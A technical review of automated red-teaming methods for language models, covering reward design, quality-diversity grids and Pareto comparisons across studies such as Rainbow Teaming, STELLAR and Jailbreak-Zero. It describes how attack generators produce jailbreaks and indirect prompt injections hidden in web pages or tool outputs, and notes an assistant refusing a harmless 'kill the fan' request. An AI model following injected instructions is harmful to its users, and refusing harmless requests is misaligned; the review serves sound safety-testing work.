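In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) split the problem into two steps, first collecting varied goals and then training a generator to write effective attacks for them. The target was GPT-4 Turbo and the generators were about the size of GPT-3.5, so the results come from 2024 systems.

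One of their two tasks was *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or tool output that the target reads for the user. For example, a restaurant's web page might contain an instruction to recommend daily exercise, which a car assistant reading the page should ignore. To get goals for this task, the researchers showed GPT-4 Turbo a few examples and asked for 200 more at a time. Each goal paired an instruction (persuade the user to exercise daily) with a criterion for checking the reply (it urges daily exercise).

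For the second task, making the target produce unsafe text, a language model turned requests from an existing collection of human-written attacks into similar pairs. Few of the original requests worked on GPT-4 Turbo, but they were needed only for variety.

Each criterion had its own yes-or-no question, such as "Does this text urge daily exercise?" A language model read the target's reply and answered the question, and the score was the probability it gave to "yes". A single classifier could not have graded the injection task, because urging exercise is a failure only when the user asked about something else.

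The full reward was a product:

R = R_success × R_example × R_style × R_length.

R_success was the grading rule's score. For unsafe text, it was the average of that score and a general moderation classifier's score.

R_example measured how similar each attack was to an example attack supplied with the seed. The examples differed from one another, so rewarding similarity to them kept attacks for different goals distinct. The researchers passed the cosine similarity through an S-shaped function centred on 0.75, so a similarity of 0.65 gave a reward of 0.27 and one of 0.85 gave 0.73.

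R_length fell from about 1 for short attacks to about 0.5 for long ones. Without this term, the generator could raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text. Beutel and colleagues also considered short attacks more valuable, since real users are more likely to come up with them.

Beutel and colleagues multiplied the terms so that the generator would not give up on one aim to do better on another.

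### Rewarding a change of style

Even with varied goals, Beutel and colleagues noticed that attacks on different subjects often followed nearly the same sentence pattern. They therefore had the generator make five attempts at each goal during training. After each attempt, a message told it whether the attempt had worked and asked for a different one. From the second attempt on, the generator earned

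R_style = 1 − (similarity to the closest earlier attempt at the same goal).

An ordinary embedding is a poor basis for this reward because it mixes the goal with the style. Suppose an embedding has four numbers, of which the first two reflect the topic and the last two the style:

- A, a polite request about ratings: (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0)
- B, a slang request about ratings: (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6)
- C, a polite request about parking: (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0)

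| Pair | What changes | Distance | Distance in style alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Style | 0.36 | 1 |
| A and C | Topic | 0.64 | 0 |

By ordinary distance, changing only the topic looks like the bigger change. To remove the topic, the researchers took the example attacks for all the goals in a training batch, found the directions their embeddings span, and subtracted the part of each new attack's embedding that lies in those directions. In the toy case, this leaves only the last two numbers. Real examples have their own style, so the subtraction probably removes some style along with the topic.

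The style reward only compares attempts at a single goal, so a generator could earn it by using the same five tactics for every goal.

### Results against GPT-4 Turbo

For the unsafe-text task, Beutel and colleagues trained on 5,000 goals and tested on 654 others, with ten attempts at each. They compared their generators with the untrained model, with ordinary reinforcement learning, and with the curiosity method of Hong and colleagues. The table gives averages over three training runs for each trained method. Success is the share of attacks that succeeded according to the moderation classifier.

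| Method | Success | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown one example attack | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Grading rules and example similarity | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| The same, with several attempts and overall novelty | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, with several attempts and style novelty | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

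Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the grading rules and example similarity lowered the success rate by 7 points and raised overall diversity more than fivefold. The style reward then raised style diversity by about half. It also seems to have lowered the success rate by another 10 points, but the margin of error on the 79% success rate is 13 points. The curiosity method varied even more between runs, with a margin of 42 points.

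The success column overstates how often the attacks achieved their goals. Under the separate grading rules, the success rate was 15% for the generator trained on single attempts and 3% for those trained on several. Most of the attacks triggered the moderation classifier without achieving the goal they were written for. The averaged success score still gave such attacks 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, half the maximum. Seeding protects the variety of goals only if the generator has to pursue them, which this score did not require.

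The researchers also tested the reward with parts removed. Without example similarity, the grading rules increased diversity only slightly over ordinary reinforcement learning, while example similarity increased it considerably. So on this task the seeds helped mostly by tying the wording to the examples, though each setting was run only once.

On the injection task, the grading rule alone decided success, so the generator could not succeed if it ignored its goal. The researchers used 4,664 goals for training and 1,102 for testing. They trained on instructions placed in web pages and tested on instructions placed in tool outputs.

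| Method | Success | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown one example attack | 2% | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Grading rules and example similarity | 32% | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| The same, with several attempts and overall novelty | 42% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| The same, with several attempts and style novelty | 35% | 0.20 | 0.62 |

Training raised the success rate from 2% to between 32% and 42%. Overall diversity hardly changed, as one would expect if most of it came from the goals, but style diversity fell. In one published example, where the goal was to make the target name the capital of Australia, the generator trained on single attempts wrote identical attacks on its first and tenth tries, while the generator with the style reward changed its wording. All the generators were asked for something different, but attacks grew more varied from one attempt to the next only for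 those trained on several attempts.

### When more varied problems are easier

On the injection task, varying the goals lowered the success rate only slightly, perhaps because attacks could exploit the same weakness in the target for many goals. A test writer who needs difficult coding problems can't reuse one weakness this way, since each problem has to be hard in itself.

In *InfoSynth*, Garg, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write Python problems from two seed collections: the fairly simple exercises in MBPP and a set from the practice site LeetCode. GPT-4o altered a seed or combined several, for example changing "find the sum of an array" to allow arrays that may contain nested lists. It then wrote a solution and tests for each problem, ran them, and revised them over several rounds. The final set excluded problems whose solutions never passed.

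To increase variety, the researchers added a filter. GPT-4o wrote three versions of each new problem, and the filter kept the two least similar to the seeds and to the problems already written. They built each set with and without the filter and gave the problems to other models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025. A higher score for these models means the problems were easier.

| Seeds | Model tested | Solved, without filter | Solved, with filter |
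|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65% | 75% |
| MBPP | o4-mini | 70% | 77% |
| MBPP, harder versions only | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57% | 66% |
| MBPP, harder versions only | o4-mini | 63% | 72% |
| LeetCode | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42% | 48% |
| LeetCode | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49% | 46% |

With MBPP seeds, the filter made the problems easier by 7 to 10 points. Garg and colleagues attribute this to the generator, which had trouble writing hard problems that were conceptually far from its seeds. The self-check probably adds to the effect, because an unfamiliar problem gets into the set only if GPT-4o can solve it. Judging by the published percentages, when GPT-4o wrote only harder versions, about 220 of 1,000 problems passed the check without the filter and about 470 passed with it. The filter seems to have selected problems that were easier for GPT-4o itself.

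The LeetCode results are unclear because the final sets had fewer than 180 problems each, so a difference of 3 to 6 points could easily be due to chance. Faulty problems don't explain the MBPP results, since manual checks of 100 problems from each set found that 96% to 98% were correct.

The trade-off also appeared in the opposite direction. When GPT-4o wrote only harder versions of the MBPP problems, Claude's score without the filter fell from 65% to 57%, but the problems concentrated on fewer topics.

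Garg and colleagues distinguish diversity, the spread of problems within a set, from novelty, the set's distance from its seeds. A set can be very novel without being diverse if its problems all lie in the same unfamiliar area. The filter increased diversity, but its effect on novelty is uncertain because the paper's text describes a gain while its figure captions describe a loss.

### Requiring each test to change something

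*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses an instruction to prevent repetition, without any training. A language model writes each new test from the results so far and, in some rounds, a seed case. The instruction requires the model to change some named dimensions of earlier tests, such as the persona, subject area, language, format or number of turns, and to record which ones it changed. For example, if a driver asks about the minimum rating in one test, the next might come from a passenger, in German, spread over two messages. A reviewer can use the record to check whether the new test is really different.

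The researchers ran CART against Kimi K2.6 with every pairing of seven models as generator and judge. Kimi K2.6 failed 8.1% to 77.0% of the tests, depending on the pairing, compared with 0% to 5.5% when the researchers sent the seed cases unchanged. Adapting the seeds found more failures, but it is unknown how much the rule about dimensions contributed, because Zhang and colleagues report no diversity score and did not test the system without the rule.

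The rule also has limits by design. The generator receives short descriptions of only the 12 most recent tests and the five with the highest risk scores, so an older pattern can return unnoticed. A test can also use a new language or persona but repeat an old tactic. And the rule does not control which topics the search visits, so an adaptive search can still lose the breadth of its seeds. In a 99-round run, the first 12 rounds covered all 12 risk categories, but 58 of the remaining 87 tests went to two of them because those had produced failures.

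### Questions a shopper might ask

Varied tests can still be unlike anything a user would write. In *PQR*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for realistic questions that make a shopping assistant give unhelpful answers. They seeded the generator with 100 products (vacuums, diapers, sofas and televisions) and the products' attributes. The assistant ran on Qwen3-8B.

PQR links two search loops. One loop improves the generator's instructions. A language model writes three new sets of instructions based on which questions failed to get a helpful answer and which sounded unnatural. The first set builds on what worked, the second tries something different, and the third targets kinds of unhelpfulness that have rarely come up. The other loop rewrites individual questions by adding typos, replacing words, changing the sentence structure, or adopting a persona, situation or tone.

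In one example, the seed was a television and its number of audio inputs. The first loop turned a plain question about the inputs into "How many audio inputs and can I use a 3.5mm cable?" The second loop swapped in synonyms, added typos and deleted the "and". The assistant then gave the number of inputs but did not answer the question about the cable. It had addressed both parts before the "and" was removed, so the failure may partly reflect a garbled question.

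The researchers compared PQR with two methods that rewrite questions, PAIR and TAP, and two that improve instructions, GEPA and ACE. All the methods used GPT-5-mini. The researchers also collected questions from real shoppers.

| Source of the questions | Unhelpful answers | Realism (1 to 5) | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 32% | 1.83 | 0.58 |
| TAP | 33% | 2.31 | 0.56 |
| ACE | 40% | 2.66 | 0.43 |
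| GEPA | 46% | 3.81 | 0.36 |
| PQR | 56% | 3.66 | 0.55 |
| Real shoppers | not measured | 4.51 | 0.53 |

PAIR and TAP produced slightly more varied questions than PQR, but much less realistic ones. Lu and colleagues therefore judged each method's diversity by how close it came to that of real shoppers' questions, rather than by how high it was. Three people with experience building shopping assistants rated samples from every method, and they rated PQR's questions closest to the real ones in realism.

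These figures depend on a judge that agreed with human experts on only 77% of a sample of 30 answers. When the researchers looked for unsafe answers, PQR's questions were more realistic than PAIR's, scoring 4.36 against 1.74, but 18% of them succeeded, compared with 23% of PAIR's.

### Choosing the seeds

A tester with a fixed budget has to choose between many seeds and many attempts at each. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then N attempts spread evenly over S seeds should find failures for

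S × [1 − (1 − p)^(N/S)]

of them. With 1,000 attempts and p = 5%, that is 50 of 1,000 seeds tried once, 40 of 100 seeds tried ten times, or about 18 of 20 seeds tried 50 times. More seeds therefore give more distinct failures as long as attempts don't improve. Repeated attempts are worth more when the generator learns from them, or when the tester wants several tactics for each goal. They also reach harder goals, which a single attempt usually misses. None of the four studies varied the number of seeds at a fixed budget, so they offer no basis for recommending a number.

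Choosing the generator is also part of the effort spent on each seed. In the CART comparison, which used the same target and judges throughout, the failure rate averaged 58% with GPT-5.5 as the generator and 13% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another option is to train several generators on different examples, as Huang and colleagues did with EMBER.

Seeds do not have to cause failures themselves, but they should be distinct, valid and easy to grade. Ten wordings of the minimum-rating problem add little more than one wording does. The grading criterion should be narrow, such as "recommends a car park that is closed", because a broad one such as "gives a wrong answer" lets the generator use the same rating error for every seed.

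Gaps in a seed list are hard to notice because coverage counts only the categories someone thought to include. A list written by a language model inherits that model's tendencies, and a collection of past attacks reflects what people have already tried. A grid of predefined categories can have the same gaps. Generation can fill some of them. Garg and colleagues' system produced many more problems on topics that were rare in MBPP, and 37 of the 41 tests in one CART run used no seed.

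A generator seldom finds a missing category without help, though, as Lal and colleagues found with toxic comments. At OpenAI, internal teams set the first testing priorities, and outside experts then refine or expand them. For the navigation assistant, a tester could also compare the seed list with drivers' real requests and complaints.

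## Searching with a grid or an archive

A seed list directs the generator to different areas but doesn't record what has worked in them. *Quality-diversity search* does both. It stores the best example so far in each of many categories and writes new examples by altering the stored ones. It can therefore take a trick that works in questions about ratings and reuse it in questions about parking.

### One example per cell

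The best-known version is MAP-Elites, an algorithm from 2015. The tester chooses a few features and divides each into categories. Every combination of categories is a *cell* in a grid. The search puts some initial examples into the grid and then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a stored example at random.
2. Alter it to make a new one.
3. Test the new example on the target and work out which cell it belongs in.
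4. Store it if that cell is empty or if it does better than the example already there, which it then replaces.

Suppose a tester sorts requests to the navigation assistant by topic and style. The grid holds one request per cell, and the numbers show how often the assistant fails on it:

| | Plain | Slang | Filler word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 5% | 30% | 60% |
| Parking | 4% | 20% | empty |
| Prices | 2% | 10% | 15% |

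The search picks the request that fails 60% of the time and rewrites it as a slang question about parking. The new request fails 25% of the time, so it replaces the 20% request in that cell. Next, the search writes another rating request with a filler word, which fails 55% of the time. The search discards it, even though it is harder than all but one of the stored requests, because the request already in its cell fails 60% of the time. The weak request about prices in plain language stays in the grid until the search finds a harder one of the same kind.

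A search that kept the eight hardest requests overall would soon hold eight rating requests with filler words, each failing more than half the time. The eight requests in the grid fail only 19% of the time on average, but they cover three topics and three styles.

This even spread follows from the storage rule. With one example per cell, the normalised entropy over the filled cells is always 1, even if all the examples rely on the same trick. A tester therefore needs another measure of diversity to find out whether the grid worked.

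### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to apply quality-diversity search to attacks on language models. Its grid had 100 cells, one for each combination of ten categories of unsafe content and ten styles of request, such as slang and role play.

The researchers reversed the order of the steps and chose the destination cell first. A language model then rewrote a stored prompt twice, once to fit the new category and once to fit the new style. Choosing the cell first stopped the model from neglecting whole categories and let the researchers direct more attempts at cells where success was still low. It also removed the need for a classifier to sort the prompts, but without one, a prompt's cell shows only what the model was supposed to write.

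To decide whether a new prompt should replace the stored one, a judge compared the target's replies to both and picked the more unsafe reply. Samvelyan and colleagues preferred comparisons to scores because a score has a maximum, and once a stored prompt reaches it, a better prompt cannot score higher.

After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged 92% of the stored prompts successful against Llama 2 7B and about the same share against Llama 3 8B. It judged 98% successful against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. GPT-4 agreed with human labels on 81% of a sample, and people agreed with one another on 83%.

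The researchers also used the method to write trivia questions that Llama 2 7B answers incorrectly. They sorted questions in the grid by topic, question word and length, and a judge compared the model's answers with those of the larger Llama 2 70B. The version that altered successful questions stored in the grid filled 97% of the cells, while a version that wrote every question from scratch filled 90%. The altered questions were also harder, with an average score of 0.91 compared with 0.79, and more varied, with a Self-BLEU of 0.50 compared with 0.60.

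### Copies that spread across the grid

The storage rule stops one example from displacing the others, but variants of that example can still fill the grid. Suppose the navigation assistant tends to fail when the driver mentions being on the phone. The search can add the phone call to a plain question about parking, a slang question about prices and so on, until all nine cells hold examples that use the same trick.

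Samvelyan and colleagues noticed this risk and added a filter that discarded a rewritten prompt if its BLEU similarity to its parent exceeded 0.6. The filter removed about 24% of the rewrites. With it, the search against Llama 2 7B reached 92% success and a Self-BLEU of 0.42. Without it, success rose to 99%, but Self-BLEU rose to 0.79 because the search reused effective prompts in many cells. Most of the variety in wording therefore came from the filter, which lowered success by seven points. The filter compares only wording, and only with the parent, so the search can still reuse a tactic in new words.

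The high success rates also depend on how loosely the researchers defined success. In the main test, a prompt succeeded if it drew an unsafe reply or, in a stricter version, an unsafe reply in the right broad category. In another test, Samvelyan and colleagues wrote 1,000 prompts for 100 specific goals and allowed four replies to each. Llama Guard, the safety classifier, labeled 66 prompts successful, and these achieved 41 of the goals. The benchmark's own classifier labeled only eight successful, and these achieved seven. PAIR, which refines prompts for one goal at a time, did worse under both classifiers when it used the same rewriting model.

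### Training against the archive

Samvelyan and colleagues then tested whether the prompts could make a model safer. They ran 15 searches against Llama 2 7B, producing 1,500 prompts. They trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the searches and tested it on the 300 from the other three. The attack success rate on those 300 fell from 92% to 0.3%. Accuracy fell from 22.4% to 21.9% on a mathematics benchmark and from 41.2% to 40.5% on a general knowledge benchmark.

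The 300 test prompts came from the same search, grid and original target as the training prompts, so the model may mainly have learned to recognise the kind of prompt this search produces. When the researchers ran the search again on the retrained model, it reached a success rate of 39%. That is still far below 92%, but it is a better estimate than 0.3% of how often someone who adapts to the new model could succeed.

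### Using the grid to train generators

Rainbow Teaming collects prompts but doesn't train the model that writes them. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, used a grid to train generators. Their grid had 14 categories of unsafe content and 11 styles, or 154 cells. The generator's instructions named a cell, and its reward was the average over replies of

P(reply fits the category) × P(prompt fits the style) × (score for an unsafe reply).

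If these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the reward is 0.65. If the prompt works just as well but has the wrong style, the second factor might be 0.1, and the reward falls to 0.08. A generator therefore can't get much reward by using the same style everywhere. The averaged score that Beutel and colleagues used for unsafe text was more lenient, since it gave half the maximum score to an attack that missed its goal.

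Wang and colleagues trained four copies of GPT-2, each responsible for some of the styles. Every 400 steps, they reassigned the styles based on which ones each copy produced most. The archive kept many prompts per cell instead of one, and about half of the training examples came from it. Lee and colleagues' flow network also learned from stored prompts, but its store had no cells, so rare styles could drop out.

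An October 2026 revision of the paper reports averages over five runs. Coverage here is the share of the 154 cells that contain any prompt, even a weak one. The paper also gives the sum of the scores over all cells, and dividing that by the number of filled cells gives the average score in the table:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: coverage | Llama 3.1 8B: average score | Gemma 2 9B: coverage | Gemma 2 9B: average score |
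|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 0.52 | 66% | 0.52 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 58% | 0.72 | 58% | 0.72 |
| Flow network | 74% | 0.70 | 75% | 0.67 |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96% | 0.69 | 98% | 0.62 |

The new method filled nearly the whole grid, but on the first two targets its prompts were no more effective on average than those of the other trained generators. On Gemma they were somewhat less effective, perhaps because the extra cells the method filled were the hard ones. On a third target, Qwen2.5 7B, its prompts were also the most effective on average.

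Part of the gain came from naming the cell in the instructions. On Llama 3.1, this raised coverage from 60% to 75% in supervised training, before any reinforcement learning. The comparison with Rainbow Teaming is uneven because that search started from the original prompts, while the trained generators started from a larger, improved set.

Wang and colleagues measured the new method on the same grid that had shaped its reward, which gave it a further advantage. To check whether it had only learned to suit the language model that labeled the styles, they had a different one relabel them. The total score fell by 2% to 10%, depending on the target, and the new method stayed ahead of the other trained generators. They kept the same classifier for scoring replies as unsafe, so this check cannot reveal errors in the success scores.

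### Distance from an archive instead of a grid

Grids grow quickly as the tester adds features. The navigation requests that Sorokin and colleagues generated had 13 features with 11.7 million possible combinations. A two-hour run allowed about 900 tests, which could cover less than 0.01% of the combinations.

Their search program therefore works without cells. Its first version, described in *STELLAR* (2026), rewarded only failures. On three systems, it found significantly more failures than random sampling or combinatorial testing, which systematically picks tests to cover many combinations of features. In September 2026, Sorokin and colleagues introduced STELLAR-D and STELLAR-DS, two versions that also search for variety.

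Both start with a population of 20 tests. The program scores the target's replies and measures how far each request's embedding is from an archive of earlier tests, treating this distance as a separate goal to maximise. It then makes new tests by combining and altering the features of the current ones.

Because distance is a separate goal, the tester doesn't need to choose a weight for it. The program favours tests that no other test dominates, so it can keep a request that the assistant handles perfectly if that request is unlike anything in the archive. This preserves variety, but it probably also uses some of the two hours on requests that expose no failures.

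To limit this, the program periodically replaces the worst-performing tests with new ones. STELLAR-D draws the replacements uniformly at random. STELLAR-DS draws several candidates for each replacement and takes the one furthest from the archive. If the archive is full of restaurant requests and the candidates are a restaurant request and a museum request, it will usually choose the museum request.

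### What the diversified searches found

Sorokin and colleagues tested 18 configurations, each a combination of a task, a system and a language model. One task was to make a plain language model give unsafe replies. The other two targeted a navigation assistant and an assistant that controls a car's windows, lights and heating. Each of these two tasks had an open-source system and one from BMW. They ran each method six times per configuration.

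With GPT-4o as the target of the safety test, the original STELLAR found about 216 failures per run. STELLAR-DS found 114, STELLAR-D 96 and random sampling 77. The methods that found more failures covered fewer of the failure clusters. STELLAR reached 58% of the clusters, STELLAR-DS 69%, STELLAR-D 74% and random sampling 76%.

STELLAR-D thus gave up more than half of STELLAR's failures and still did not quite match the variety of random sampling. Its advantage over random sampling was 25% more failures at nearly the same coverage. The results for other models and systems were mixed. Each entry in the table gives the average number of failures per run, followed by coverage:

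| Test | STELLAR | STELLAR-D | STELLAR-DS | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, GPT-4o | 216, 58% | 96, 74% | 114, 69% | 77, 76% |
| Safety, average of six models | 207, 50% | 115, 60% | 120, 58% | 77, 65% |
| Navigation, open-source | 136, 75% | 89, 84% | 91, 86% | 50, 82% |
| Navigation, BMW | 196, 94% | 143, 98% | 147, 99% | 125, 94% |
| Car control, open-source | 90, 47% | 56, 47% | 50, 50% | 25, 54% |

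The diversified searches did best on navigation, where both found more failures than random sampling and covered more clusters. On safety and open-source car control, random sampling had the highest coverage of the four methods but found the fewest failures. On BMW's car-control system, the diversified searches found 149 and 147 failures, random sampling found 144, and all three covered 96% of the clusters. Average coverage across the five systems was 72% for STELLAR, 77% for STELLAR-D, and 78% for both STELLAR-DS and random sampling.

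These coverage figures don't show how many clusters a tester would find using all the failures from a run, because in each comparison the researchers kept only as many failures from each method as the least successful method found. With GPT-4o, they would have discarded about two thirds of STELLAR's failures.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are 50 clusters. Random sampling finds 77 failures, each equally likely to fall in any cluster. Another search finds 216, with half in one cluster and the rest equally likely to fall in any of the other 49. In samples of 73 failures from each search, random sampling reaches about 77% of the clusters on average and the other search about 54%. If the tester uses every failure, the averages are about 79% for random sampling and 89% for the other search. Equal samples are the right comparison for a tester who can read or train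 on only a fixed number of examples. A tester who can use every failure needs the total number of clusters each search reaches, which the study does not report.

### Claims about significance and cost

Some of the paper's conclusions are stronger than its tables allow. On the safety test, the text reports no statistically relevant difference in failures between STELLAR and the diversified searches. For GPT-4o, this can't be right if the published margins are standard deviations. Each method was run six times, and none of six values can lie more than about 2.2 standard deviations from their average, so STELLAR's worst run must have found at least 178 failures and the best diversified run at most 147. When all six runs of one method find more failures than all six of another, the Mann–Whitney test that the researchers used gives a p-value of about 0.002, well below their significance threshold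 of 0.05.

In the four averages above that cover a whole system or task, STELLAR-DS found 25% to 45% fewer failures than STELLAR. The paper's abstract says that diversified search detects fewer failures but covers a broader range. This is more accurate than the conclusion, which calls its failure detection comparable to the original's, and an earlier summary, which says that STELLAR-DS does not sacrifice failure discovery.

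The abstract also claims that all the guided searches found substantially more failures than random and combinatorial testing in nearly all configurations. By average failure count, STELLAR-D beat both in 14 of the 18 configurations, and STELLAR-DS did so in 13. Most of the exceptions were in car control. On the open-source car system, combinatorial testing found 57 failures on average, slightly more than either diversified search, although it covered only 28% of the clusters.

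The judge makes mistakes, so all these counts are somewhat uncertain. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed failures and equals 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.79 on the safety test, 0.71 for navigation, and 0.96 for car control.

### How many faults the clusters contain

To interpret the clusters, Sorokin and colleagues asked a BMW expert to review 20 tests from each cluster found for BMW's car-control system, running on GPT-5. On the expert's advice, they merged related clusters until six types of failure remained. In the most common type, the assistant carried out only part of a request. For example, when a driver asked it to turn off two lights and set the seat heating to low, it changed only the heating. In a rarer type, the assistant refused a harmless request to "kill the fan", probably because it mistook the slang for a threat.

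Several clusters could share one type of failure, so a search can raise its coverage without finding a new fault. The clusters and the distance that the diversified searches maximise also both come from embeddings. If the embedding model is very sensitive to slang or filler words, a search can increase both distance and coverage by changing the style.

Even the six types overlap. The paper's example of an unrequested action is a reply in which the assistant closed the windows and switched off the headlights. The paper also uses this reply as an example of a false confirmation, but with a longer version of the request in which the driver complains about the open windows and the headlights. With that complaint included, the action no longer looks unrequested.

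### What a grid leaves out

A grid can have the same gaps as a seed list. Suppose the navigation assistant fails only when a driver corrects an earlier request. The grid of topics and styles has no cell for corrections, so nothing directs the search toward them. If the search finds one by chance, it will store the correction in another cell, such as slang questions about parking, or discard it because that cell already holds a harder request.

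Finer categories help only if the tester knows which distinctions matter, and each added feature multiplies the number of cells to fill. Keeping several examples per cell, as Wang and colleagues did, preserves some of the weaker failures that a grid with one example per cell would discard. They acknowledge that a different list of styles could change their scores and leave a systematic test to future work.

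A search can also form its categories as it goes, by grouping similar examples into *species* and choosing parents from different species. The result then depends on what counts as similar. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) compared embedding distance with a language model's estimate of whether each prompt logically implies the other. They combined each measure with two grouping methods, one that compares every prompt with the leader of its group and one that links neighbouring prompts into chains.

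Chaining can group prompts that have little in common. "Find a restaurant rated four" is close to "find a restaurant rated four with parking", which is close to "find a restaurant with parking", which is close to "find parking". The first and last could end up in one species although they test different things. On 3,139 stored prompts, chaining with the implication measure put 96% of the grouped prompts into a single species, and 81% of the grouped prompts were off topic for their species. With embedding distance, fewer than 2% were off topic.

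Shelar and Desell then ran each combination ten times, with 2,000 tests per run, using Llama 3.1 8B as both generator and target. The table gives medians, with difficulty measured as the average score of the 50 best prompts:

| Similarity measure and grouping | Species | Score of the top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance, leaders | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embedding distance, chains | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication, leaders | 60.5 | 0.63 |
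| Implication, chains | 2 | 0.80 |

A search without species scored 0.60. The differences between leaders and chains are uncertain, because both confidence intervals include zero. In every version, the top 50 prompts became less varied as their scores rose, and more species did not reliably slow the loss of variety.

The two versions with chains had the same median score but very different failures. With embedding distance, 21 species had a best prompt that scored above 0.9, and they covered 20 starting topics. With the implication measure, 70 ungrouped prompts scored above 0.9, but they came from only seven topics, and 34 came from the same starting prompt.

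## Comparing methods on a Pareto front

Often one generator makes the target fail more frequently and another writes more varied examples. Which one is better depends on what the examples are for, so a tester cannot choose between them from a Pareto front alone. The front shows which methods to rule out and how much the success rate falls among the remaining methods as diversity rises.

### Dominance

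Ceyhan (2026), in *ParetoChat*, defines dominance formally for any number of goals. With two goals, let s be a method's success rate and d its diversity, both measured so that higher is better. Method A dominates method B if

s(A) ≥ s(B) and d(A) ≥ d(B), and at least one of the two is strictly greater.

Most generators have a setting that trades success for diversity, such as a novelty weight, so each generator corresponds to a set of points. Li and Yao (2017), in *Dominance Move*, extend the definition to sets, so that P dominates Q if every point in Q is dominated by some point in P. A tester then has no reason to use Q, however much they value diversity. Li and Yao add that this is rare in practice, because each set is usually better in some part of the trade-off.

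### Running the comparison

A fair comparison takes five steps:

1. Fix the target, the judge, the budget and the number of examples used to measure diversity.
2. Run each method at several values of whatever setting controls its diversity.
3. Repeat the runs and plot every result with its margin of error.
4. Remove the points that another point dominates.
5. Compare the methods' diversity at equal success.

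The budget should include training and failed attempts, since a method may need a million trial prompts before it writes a usable test. Sorokin and colleagues simplified this by giving every search the same running time.

Margins of error matter because a method can drop off the front by chance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) repeats a warning from research on model evaluation that small tests give wide intervals and unreliable comparisons. Suppose two generators succeed with 56.2% and 52.5% of their examples, a difference of 3.7 points. With 100 examples from each, the 95% margin on that difference is about 14 points. Shrinking the margin to 3.7 points takes about 1,400 examples from each. A tester can also resample both the examples and the runs many times, recompute the front each time, and report how often each point stays on it.

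The last step guards against a generator that looks varied only because it has learned less, like Tava's half-rate generator. Zhao and colleagues did this when they matched the curiosity method's success rate to DiveR-CT's.

### Three points from Jailbreak-Zero

In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of varying one diversity setting. Their generator was Gemma 3 27B, the target was Llama 3.1 8B, and the judge was the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. The generator wrote thousands of prompts for each of 14 categories of unsafe content, working from a description of the category. The researchers sent each prompt to the target five times and counted it as a success only if the judge marked all five replies unsafe. This test is strict, since a prompt that draws an unsafe reply 80% of the time passes only 33% of the time.

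The diversity measure is the number of topics found by clustering the embeddings of 1,000 successful prompts per category. This number can be high even if the prompts use the same tactic on every topic.

They then fine-tuned the generator with *direct preference optimisation*, which uses pairs of examples and makes the preferred one in each pair more probable. Here the preferred prompt had succeeded and the other had not. Each training set contained 2,000 successful prompts per category, chosen in a different way. The uniform set was a plain sample of successes. For the moderately deduplicated set, they started with 3,000 successes and repeatedly removed one of the two most similar prompts until 2,000 were left. For the strongly deduplicated set, they did the same but started with 5,000.

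| Training data | Success | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 56.2% | 181.9 |
| Moderately deduplicated | 54.9% | 216.1 |
| Strongly deduplicated | 52.5% | 346.4 |

None of these generators dominates another, because each row has less success and more topics than the one above it.

### What a weighted sum cannot select

The simplest way to choose among the three is to give each a score,

score = success + w × topics,

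and pick the highest. The moderately deduplicated generator has 34.2 more topics than the uniform one and 1.3 points less success, so it scores higher only if w is above 1.3/34.2, or 0.038. It has 130.3 fewer topics than the strongly deduplicated one and 2.4 points more success, so it scores higher than that one only if w is below 2.4/130.3, or 0.018. No weight meets both conditions. As w rises past 0.022, the choice jumps from the uniform data straight to the strong deduplication.

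At 54.9% success, the line between the two outer points passes through 239.7 topics. The middle generator has only 216.1, so it lies below the line. Ceyhan notes that weighted sums generally find only *supported* points, and this point is not supported. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which the front bends inward along its whole length and a weighted sum finds only the two ends.

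With a minimum requirement, the middle point can be the best choice. If the tester wants the most topics with a success rate of at least 54%, the moderately deduplicated generator fits best.

The middle generator is less attractive if the tester can mix examples from different generators. Taking 65% of the prompts from the uniform generator and 35% from the strongly deduplicated one gives the same 54.9% success rate. If the topics were fixed categories, 1,000 successes from this mixture would cover at least 237 of them on average, more than the middle generator does. The expected number of topics in a sample is a concave function of the topics' probabilities, so a mixture's expected count is never below the weighted average of the two generators' counts.

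The dip is also small. Half a point more success would have put the middle generator on the line. The published table has no margins of error, and two training runs with identical settings could easily differ by that much.

### The price of diversity before and after fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues also tried to increase diversity without fine-tuning. For half of the prompts, they showed the generator an earlier success and told it not to repeat the topic. This raised the number of topics by 15%, from 196.1 to 225.3, and lowered success from 21.1% to 16.3%. With fine-tuning, strong deduplication raised the number of topics by 90% over the uniform data and lowered success by 3.7 points. Success fell by 0.16 points per extra topic with the prompt change and by 0.02 with deduplication.

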